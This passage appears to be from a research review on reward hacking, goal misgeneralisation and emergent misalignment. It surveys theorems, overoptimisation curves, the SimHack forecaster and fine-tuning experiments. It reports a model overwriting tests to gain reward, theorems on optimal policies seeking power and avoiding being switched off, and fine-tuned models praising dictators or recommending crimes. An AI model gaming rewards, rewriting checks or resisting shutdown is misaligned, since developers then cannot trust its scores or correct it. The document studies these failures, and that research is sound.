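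Two policies show why the condition is necessary. Their visit counts always lie on a line. A proxy can do only three things with them: rank them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward; reverse them, which makes it hackable; or treat them as equal, which makes it trivial. With three policies, A, B and C, a useful proxy is possible. If their true scores are 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that scores them 1, 2 and 2 treats B and C as equal but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

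Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts reversals that training is very unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. If C's true score were 1.5, moving from B to C would still make the rewards hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But a system that started with A as its base policy and ended at C would have earned more true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count the change as hacking.

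Positive results are possible under the weaker definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that its method rules out hackability in this sense.

### Learned world models

A similar problem arises when the reward is correct but the system's predictions are wrong. Some systems plan with a world model, a learned model of how each action changes the situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

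The argument of Skalse and colleagues doesn't carry over directly because a policy's average reward is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares two gradients at each policy. One points in the direction that most improves performance in the world model, and the other in the direction that most improves real performance. Unless they point the same way, some small change to the policy improves performance in the model and worsens it in reality. If they point the same way throughout an open set, all policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality. So, again leaving trivial cases aside, a world model is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality. The hackability theorem follows as a special case.

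The encouraging result for finite sets has no counterpart here. Even with the corrected condition, some tasks have no non-trivial world model that is both unexploitable and different from reality in its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore asks when the disagreements must be small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let a discount factor γ reduce the weight of each later step, which gives an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces for any action. No pair of policies can then have the model and reality disagreeing by more than ε each, as long as the horizon is no longer than

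H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty for leaving the starting policy can fail to prevent hacking if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy as

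U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

Suppose that under the starting policy, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A new policy could produce such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy score by at least 10 points, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15. If the policy instead produced errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers, it would still gain at least 10 points, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0024. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can gain any amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

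The true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves almost as it did before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V itself is light-tailed, the gain in true value goes to zero along with the divergence. The penalised optimum described earlier doesn't exist in this case, because for every policy there is another with a better penalised score.

The penalty is much more effective when the tails are light. If the probability of an error above x were e^(−x), the same 10-point gain would require a divergence of about 10, however far into the tail the policy went. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty is weakened.

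Independence is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true quality but is non-zero only for middling answers. Excellent answers are therefore scored accurately, while a middling answer occasionally gets an enormous score by mistake. As the required proxy score rises, the answers that meet it are increasingly likely to be middling, and their average true value falls back to that of the starting policy.

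Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the gains in the theorem require little divergence.

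This is modest evidence that ordinary preference models have light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the errors can only be guessed from the scores it measured. Other rewards may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. A reward with an upper limit can't have this problem, but it can still be hacked, as when Qwen3-4B overwrote tests that gave a bounded score.

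### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the best-known measurements of what happens when a system optimises a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked the gold score.

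They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller β and so declined less.

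These are fitted laws. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

The constants don't transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be too loose or too strict for the other.

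Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution and an average of zero. The expected gold score of an answer whose proxy score is u is then

u × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gold score never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

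Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from their light-tail theorem, which also rules out a decline when errors are independent. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality are related, but they accept that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavy-tailed errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for reinforcement learning to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve, which supports its shape, but its constants were refitted to the new data.

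Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive part of the curve. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A system learns about them from M comparisons between answers and can move a divergence of at most K from its starting policy. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, its average gain in true reward is at most

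σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The square root comes from the normal distribution. The best of n draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average when n is large, and selecting it produces a divergence of about ln n. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence, until the gain reaches the limit set by the information in the comparisons. More data raises this limit very slowly, by about 37% when the number of relevant comparisons goes from 100 to 10,000.

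Aouad and colleagues tested the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of three sizes and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), as predicted. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free preferences and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well with error-free preferences and slightly better with noisy ones.

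The derivation accounts for the initial rise and the ceiling, but not for the fall. Aouad and colleagues show that a system can get near the ceiling when the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. A policy's proxy score then equals its true score on average, so optimising the proxy harder can't make things worse. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left tests on trained policies to future work.

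### Optimal policies and power

Turner, whose doubts about reward as a target were discussed earlier, was also lead author of a much-cited 2021 paper. Skalse and colleagues summarize its theorem as proving that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. Power here roughly means the ability to reach many different outcomes.

Suppose an agent can go left, where there is one final outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. If each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution, the best outcome is on the right three times out of four, so the optimal policy goes right for 75% of reward functions. If going left means being switched off and there are 99 outcomes on the right, the figure is 99%. This holds even if the agent doesn't value survival, because staying on keeps more outcomes available.

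Turner has since warned against applying the theorem to trained systems, which need not be optimal. Suppose the agent in the example with four outcomes starts out choosing at random. It hasn't yet learned to pick the best of the three outcomes on the right, so the direction of the first updates depends on whether their average reward is higher than the reward on the left. If the rewards come from a symmetric distribution, this is true for only 50% of reward functions, even though going right is optimal for 75%. Later updates may make up the difference as the agent learns which outcome on the right is best, but the theorem doesn't cover that process.

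Developers don't draw a reward function at random, so a theorem that "most reward functions" favour power is by itself weak evidence about the one they wrote. Other arguments that count possibilities have the same problem. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously established that power-seeking makes even slight errors in the reward potentially catastrophic.

### Which policy does training reach?

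All these theorems concern which policies exist or which would be optimal, and none describes what happens during training. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the order in which training tries policies, because they consider that process poorly understood. They warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Kwa and colleagues likewise say that whether a penalised system ends up with high reward and no real gain depends on the dynamics of training. Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a compressed reward, but their survey offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't prove it.

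The policies A, B and C show how much the missing information can matter. Suppose they are three possible answers, and training with the natural gradient starts with probabilities of about 99% for A, 1% for B and one in a million for C. After time t, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(rt), where r is its proxy score. The average true reward rises from 1 to about 1.77 at t = 6.5 as probability shifts from A to B. Probability then shifts from B to C, and the average true reward falls to 0.12 by t = 12.

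If C instead starts at one in a trillion, the true reward at t = 12 is almost exactly 2, and C doesn't overtake B until about t = 23. A developer who stopped the run at t = 12 would have a nearly perfect system in this case and a nearly useless one in the other, even though both have the same, equally hackable rewards.

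## Experiments that predict how reward-trained systems act in new situations

The calculation with answers A, B and C covers a single prompt, but rewarding an answer to one prompt also changes a network's answers to other prompts, including some that never appear in training. A short formula gives the size of this change. Researchers have recently tested predictors with a similar structure on agents that navigate mazes and on language models that learn to hack.

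### The effect of one update on other answers

Suppose a system gives answer a to prompt x, and the answer has advantage A. The policy gradient moves the parameters by

Δθ = η A ∇ln π(a | x)

where Δ now stands for a change. If the step is small, the log-probability of another answer a′ to another prompt x′ changes by

Δ ln π(a′ | x′) ≈ η A [∇ln π(a′ | x′) · ∇ln π(a | x)]

The term in square brackets is the gradient overlap, calculated here for log-probabilities. With a learning rate of 0.01, an advantage of 2 and an overlap of 5, the other answer's log-probability rises by 0.1, which makes that answer about 10.5% more likely. An overlap of −5 makes it about 9.5% less likely.

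*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives a version of this formula for reward-weighted updates to individual tokens. The derivation omits terms that grow with the square of the step size, so it is less accurate for larger steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses an equivalent form, taken from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for ordinary fine-tuning. That form separates how strongly a training example pushes on the network's outputs from how much that push affects the outputs for another prompt. The paper applies it only to the first token of each answer because the calculation is complicated for whole answers.

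The formula is derived from the update rule, but researchers have to calculate the overlap from the network's gradients, separately for each pair of answers, and the values can change as the network learns. They stay nearly fixed in the lazy networks described earlier, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) assumes that the same is true when language models learn from reward. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found a weaker form of stability in language model fine-tuning, where the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly the same. If this also holds for reward training, researchers could use overlaps measured early in a run to estimate which behaviours will spread, though not by how much.

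### The coin at the end of the level

An early demonstration of how much depends on the overlap used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

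Langosco and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" to mean the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some reward than like an arbitrary policy. A "goal" in this sense describes behaviour, and the network doesn't need to represent it internally.

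The training reward could not have prevented this. Every move towards the coin was also a move to the right, so a policy of collecting coins earned the same reward as a policy of running right. When the coin is behind the agent, its behavior depends on how much that screen overlaps with the ones it saw in training.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see.

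Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In those levels, running past the coin scores worse than collecting it, so updates can favor collecting it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere. A maze task required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. These results support varying the training levels, but they don't show how much variety a new task will need.

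In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the next set of experiments, agents tended to follow shape rather than colour, the opposite of what someone reasoning from this precedent would expect.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) aimed to use a description of an agent's training to predict what it will pursue. Their agents saw an image of a small maze containing a goal object, such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

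Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one on each object, for 3 million steps each. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps, producing 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents, whose training sequences included mazes with a distractor (a second object that earned nothing), brought the total to 298.

Each agent was tested in mazes with two objects, and the object it reached first, if any, was recorded. There were 24 test objects, including some with a new colour, green, or one of two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

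Training gave the agents no reason to choose consistently between two objects, so Brown and Young first checked whether they did. They gave each object a score s for each agent, using a method developed for rating chess players, in which

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If A scores one point more than B and B scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent. This figure doesn't measure how well the preferences could be predicted from training, because the scores came from each agent's own choices.

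The preferences also depended on training in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, even though neither earned a reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's pursuit of that feature and taught it less about the new goal's other feature. After training on a red cross, agents that had already learned to pursue another red object valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that pursues anything red already reaches red crosses, which leaves little for reward to improve. The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Performance often dropped when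 the goal changed, but in some sequences it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent with ten numbers, w, and simulates training on those. It gives each object the value

V = φ · S w

where φ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the four colours and six shapes the object has. S is a table of constants called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

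p = e^V / (1 + e^V)

The simulation then uses gradient ascent to increase

J = p + τ h(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half, and τ sets its weight. The entropy term prevents the value from growing without limit. The gradient is

∇J = (1 − τV) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in the calculation for a rare exploit. The factor in the first brackets falls to zero when V = 1/τ, so each stage of training moves the value of its goal towards the same target. The second stage starts from the values the first stage produced. If there is a distractor, the gradient has an extra term that lowers the value of the distractor's features.

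The saliency matrix has 55 adjustable entries. Adding τ and a starting value for w gives 57 constants, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young chose them to make the predicted choices match the measured ones as closely as possible.

A small example shows how the method produces the patterns in the experiment. Suppose cross and ring each have a saliency of 2 and red has a saliency of 1. Suppose also that all values start at zero, the target is 5, and training on one feature has no direct effect on another. Each feature gains value in proportion to the square of its saliency, because saliency affects both how fast its number in w changes and how much that number adds to the value. Training on a red cross therefore splits the target of 5 into a value of 4 for cross and 1 for red.

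If the agent then trains on a red ring, the red ring starts with a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining 4 points also divide 4 to 1, so ring gets 3.2 and red rises to 1.8. Cross stays at 4 because nothing in the second stage changes it. The table compares this with other ways of training, and its last column gives the predicted probability of choosing a cross over a ring of the same colour.

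| Training | Cross | Red | Ring | Cross over ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4 | 31% |
| Both goals at once | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 50% |
| Red ring only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2% |

An agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would thus still prefer crosses. The order matters here only because both goals are red. If the goals were a black cross and a red ring, training on one would not affect the other's features, so reversing the order would change nothing. Brown and Young's agents likewise showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

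### A small stand-in for gradient overlap

The saliency matrix plays the same role in this method as gradient overlap does in the one-step formula. The gradient of an object's value with respect to w is Sᵀφ, so the overlap between objects φ and φ′ is

φ′ · S Sᵀ φ

Brown and Young interpret SSᵀ as a measure of how similarly the network treats two objects. According to their fitted constants, a small training step that raises the value of a red cross also raises the value of a blue cross 63% as much and that of a red ring 25% as much. The same step lowers the value of a blue ring by 13% of the red cross's increase, even though the two objects share no feature.

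The matrix is a coarse substitute for the real gradient overlaps. It gives each pair of objects a single number that stays the same across maze layouts and throughout training. Brown and Young also inferred the matrix from the agents' choices. A more direct test would calculate the gradient overlaps in the agents' networks and check whether they match the matrix.

The fitted matrix also accounts for colour and shape more precisely. Its entries for individual features are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. So an agent trained on a red cross should mainly follow shape, while one trained on a red diamond should lean towards colour, and Brown and Young observed both. The preference for a yellow gem over a red line in the earlier maze experiment doesn't necessarily conflict with their results, because a particular colour can matter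 more than a particular shape. But the matrix has no entries for yellow or for lines, so it can't predict that preference.

### How well the predictions held up

Brown and Young calculated prediction error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measured and predicted choices. They compared the method with simpler versions of itself and tested it on kinds of training they had not used in the fitting.

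| Version | Held-out training sequences | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

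The test on two-stage training is the most informative because agents trained in one stage provide no information about what happens when the goal changes, so the prediction had to come from the simulated update rule. The prediction's error was about half that of assigning every outcome an equal chance. It was also 30% lower than that of the version that considers only the last stage, which is good evidence that earlier training still influences an agent's preferences.

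The evidence that the method captures the effect of order is much weaker. On held-out sequences, ignoring order raised the error by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. The gap was larger, about 8%, when the constants came from one-stage training. The small difference may be partly because, as in the worked example, training on both goals at once gives values fairly close to those from training on them in sequence, whereas forgetting the first goal gives very different ones. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their method may not fully capture them.

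With constants fitted to all the data, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the possibility of reaching neither object and looked only at relative preference. Some of the error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of a colour value and a shape value. Fitting separate colour and shape values to every agent's own choices gives an error of 0.125, while fitting a separate value for every object gives 0.092. The agents therefore had some preferences for particular combinations that such a sum can't represent. The method's error on the same data was 0.151, with 57 constants compared to 2,980 for the separate colour and shape values.

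### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Brown and Young predict what an agent will pursue after training. Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, has a similar structure but predicts when a behaviour will take over during training. For each programming problem, it records the probability that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At every simulated step, it samples answers, compares each answer's reward with the others in its group, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all the problems.

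SimHack models how problems affect each other by fitting two sets of numbers for each problem. One set describes how strongly rewarded answers to that problem influence other problems, and the other describes how strongly the problem responds to such influence. Multiplying one problem's influence numbers by another's response numbers gives SimHack's equivalent of gradient overlap. True gradient overlap is symmetric, because the inner product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order, but SimHack can fit a strong influence in one direction and a weak one in the other.

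These influences help explain why the starting rate of hacking doesn't determine its onset, contrary to what the two-answer calculation suggests. For example, two models could both hack in 0.1% of their answers, the first at the same rate on every problem and the second 1% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. If problems didn't affect each other, the first model would reach a 50% hacking rate under the ordinary gradient after about 506 units of time. The second would reach 50% on its tenth of the problems after 54 units, but its overall rate could never exceed 10%. But if the problems overlap enough, hacking can spread from that tenth to the others, and the second model may reach 50% overall long before the first.

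The starting rate also can't account for differences between training recipes for the same model, which SimHack simulates. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with a single recipe, then tested it on eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. They estimated the larger model's starting probabilities from its answers before training, but used none of its training runs for the fit. SimHack's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the recipe in question. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed order, compared with 0.67.

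The SimHack simulator can do better than five real runs because onset varies a lot by chance. The median of five runs is therefore a noisy estimate, whereas SimHack averages over 100 simulated runs. Its advantage almost disappeared for unusually early onsets, which matter more to a developer deciding when to stop. On the measure Deng and colleagues used for these, where lower is better, SimHack scored 0.079 and the five runs scored 0.083.

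One of the eight recipes also made the average error look slightly lower than it should. With the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of the runs reached the onset threshold before training ended. Deng and colleagues recorded the final step for such runs. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

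A stronger test used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. From a set of orders they had designed, Deng and colleagues selected four that the simulator predicted would delay hacking, and trained real models with them. On average, hacking took hold 96.6% later than with four comparison orders. Across all eight orders, predicted and observed onset had a rank correlation of 0.79. The comparison orders included one that put the most hack-prone problems first, so the improvement over an ordinary random order may be smaller. Still, the researchers made these predictions before the runs, which could have shown them to be wrong.

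Training commonly starts with easy problems, but in these tests hacking appeared earlier with that order than with many of the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that it leaves the hardest problems until late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. Their explanation agrees with the earlier calculation that exploits should dominate on problems the model can hardly ever solve.

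### Training reward and network weights as predictors

A system's training score is simpler to check, but it can't reveal what the system pursues, since CoinRun agents that collect coins and those that run right score the same in training. The score may not even predict how capable the system will be on new tasks.

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained by GRPO on different selections of mathematics problems. Across the runs, the correlation between training reward and later test accuracy was −0.18, so reward accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Across the averages for seven selection methods, the correlation was 0.03. One selection contained the problems that least activated a set of network components important for reasoning. Models trained on it earned an average reward of 0.265 but scored 85.8% on a test of grade-school mathematics.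 Models trained on randomly selected problems earned 0.470 and scored 83.8%.

Low reward isn't a sign of good training either. Training on the full collection produced the lowest reward, 0.200, and those models scored 83.7% on the same test. Much of the difference in reward probably reflects the problems themselves, since a model will score lower on a harder set whether or not it is learning more. The result is therefore a reason not to compare training reward across different sets of problems, but it doesn't show that reward is uninformative when the problems stay the same. The experiments also cover only one family of mathematics models, with at most five runs for each selection.

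Researchers can also look for statistical patterns in the trained weights. Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained thousands of agents, measured how well they performed in unseen levels and fitted neural networks to predict this performance from the agents' weights. In a simple maze game, the predictions correlated with the measured performance at 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the type of predictor. In CoinRun, the correlation was only 0.42 to 0.57.

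The better of the two CoinRun predictors used summary statistics such as the variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer. Moulin and colleagues selected the statistics separately for each game, and the selections were quite different. For example, the maze predictor used three first-layer statistics, while the CoinRun predictor used none. Still, when the researchers added the predicted score to the training objective, new agents performed better in unseen levels of both games. But there is no explanation of why the weights should have these statistics, so it isn't clear what to expect in a third game. A predicted score also doesn't show which goal an agent will pursue when it fails.

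### Applying the five checks

Latent policy gradients and SimHack fall between a calculation in an approximate model and a fitted law. The form of their equations comes from the update rule, and their constants come from reference runs. Because of the update rule, constants from one kind of training can help predict the results of another. A curve fitted to the preferences of one-stage agents could not represent a second stage.

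Both methods state their premises explicitly and derive their conclusions by simulating training forwards. Researchers tested both on training sequences or recipes they had kept out of the fit, so the predictions could have failed. Latent policy gradients assumes that values add up across features and that the similarity between objects is fixed, while SimHack assumes that a few numbers per problem can represent how problems influence each other. These assumptions have little independent support, since the evidence for them is mostly that the predictions work. As batch normalisation showed, a successful prediction can leave it unclear which premise was responsible. The near-tie with the version that ignores order is a small example of this problem.

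The known range is narrow in both cases. Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages and one run per sequence. Within those limits, they showed that the method transfers from one stage to two and from mazes without distractors to mazes with them. They don't claim it would work for goals without simple features like colour and shape.

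SimHack transferred from a smaller model to a larger one, and to different learning rates, problem orders and numbers of answers per problem. Both models were from the Qwen3 family, and all the training recipes used the same collection of programming problems. Deng and colleagues also studied another flaw, which let a model pass by memorising the examples in the prompt, but they refitted SimHack on runs with that flaw. Nobody has shown that constants fitted to one flaw can predict the spread of another.

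Both methods also need reference data on every feature or problem they make predictions about. Brown and Young could predict choices involving green objects because they had seen how other agents responded to green. The equations would lack a constant for a colour no reference agent had seen, or for a programming problem outside the collection. A developer would then have to measure the gradient overlap directly or guess it from a similar case.

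## Experiments on how fine-tuned language models generalise

Brown and Young could test their agents on every pair of objects in the experiment, but nobody can test a language model on everything users may ask it. This limit matters all the more because fine-tuning on one subject sometimes changes a model's answers on subjects that do not appear in the training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

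In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, its answers to questions unrelated to programming sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The second figure is safer to quote because those questions could not have been picked for the answers they produced. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

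Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since both models learned to write nearly the same text, the code alone can't explain the effect.

The effect varies a lot between models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both of Betley and colleagues' data sets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the order Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open-weight models.

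Fine-tuning can also produce broad misalignment when the data aren't obviously bad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. Part of the effect may therefore be forgetting, in which any further training on unusual data weakens the model's earlier safety training.

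### The same reward with a different prompt

Reward training can have similar side effects. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, models that learned reward hacking also misbehaved in other ways unless the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, even though hacking earned reward either way. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such misconduct can survive later safety training, so it matters whether developers can predict it.

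A theory that takes only the reward as its input predicts the same spread under both prompts, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Such a theory omits the one-step formula's gradient overlap, which depends on the training prompt as well as the answer. Changing the prompt can change the overlap while the advantage stays the same.

Suppose each rewarded hack adds 0.01 to the log-odds of sabotage under one prompt and 0.001 under the other. After 500 rewarded hacks, the sabotage rate rises from 0.1% to 12.9% under the first prompt and to 0.16% under the second, even though every hack earned the same reward.

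Nadaf measured something close to this overlap, although in ordinary fine-tuning and not in reward training. For a set of general questions, he paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one and defined a margin M as the average log-probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. With Adam, a common training rule, the first step moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the training loss L. The push towards misalignment is therefore

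R = ∇M · (−sign ∇L)

The first training step on insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the first step on the teaching version of the same code. The difference had the expected sign for 69% of the question groups, but it was only about 7% of the push they shared. Nadaf also added text to the training prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising. This reduced the push, while scrambled text of the same length reduced it only about a tenth as much.

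So the overlap responds to framing in the right direction, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome of training. On a version of the measure that allows comparison between data sets, insecure code scored 0.0192 and ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233, so judging by the first step alone would make the chat seem more dangerous. In three models that did become broadly misaligned, the total weight changes had an overlap five to seven times smaller than that of the first step on insecure code. Nadaf did not finish training the model with the added text, so it isn't known whether the smaller overlap would have led to less misalignment.

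The measured spread can also depend on which prompts are tested. Nadaf cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a prompt contains the right cue. A low rate on ordinary questions may mean that training has tied the misconduct to a particular context without preventing it.

### A persona already in the model

Researchers developed the main explanations of emergent misalignment after they knew about the effect, so accounting for it doesn't test them. Later experiments can test these explanations if the results could show that they are wrong.

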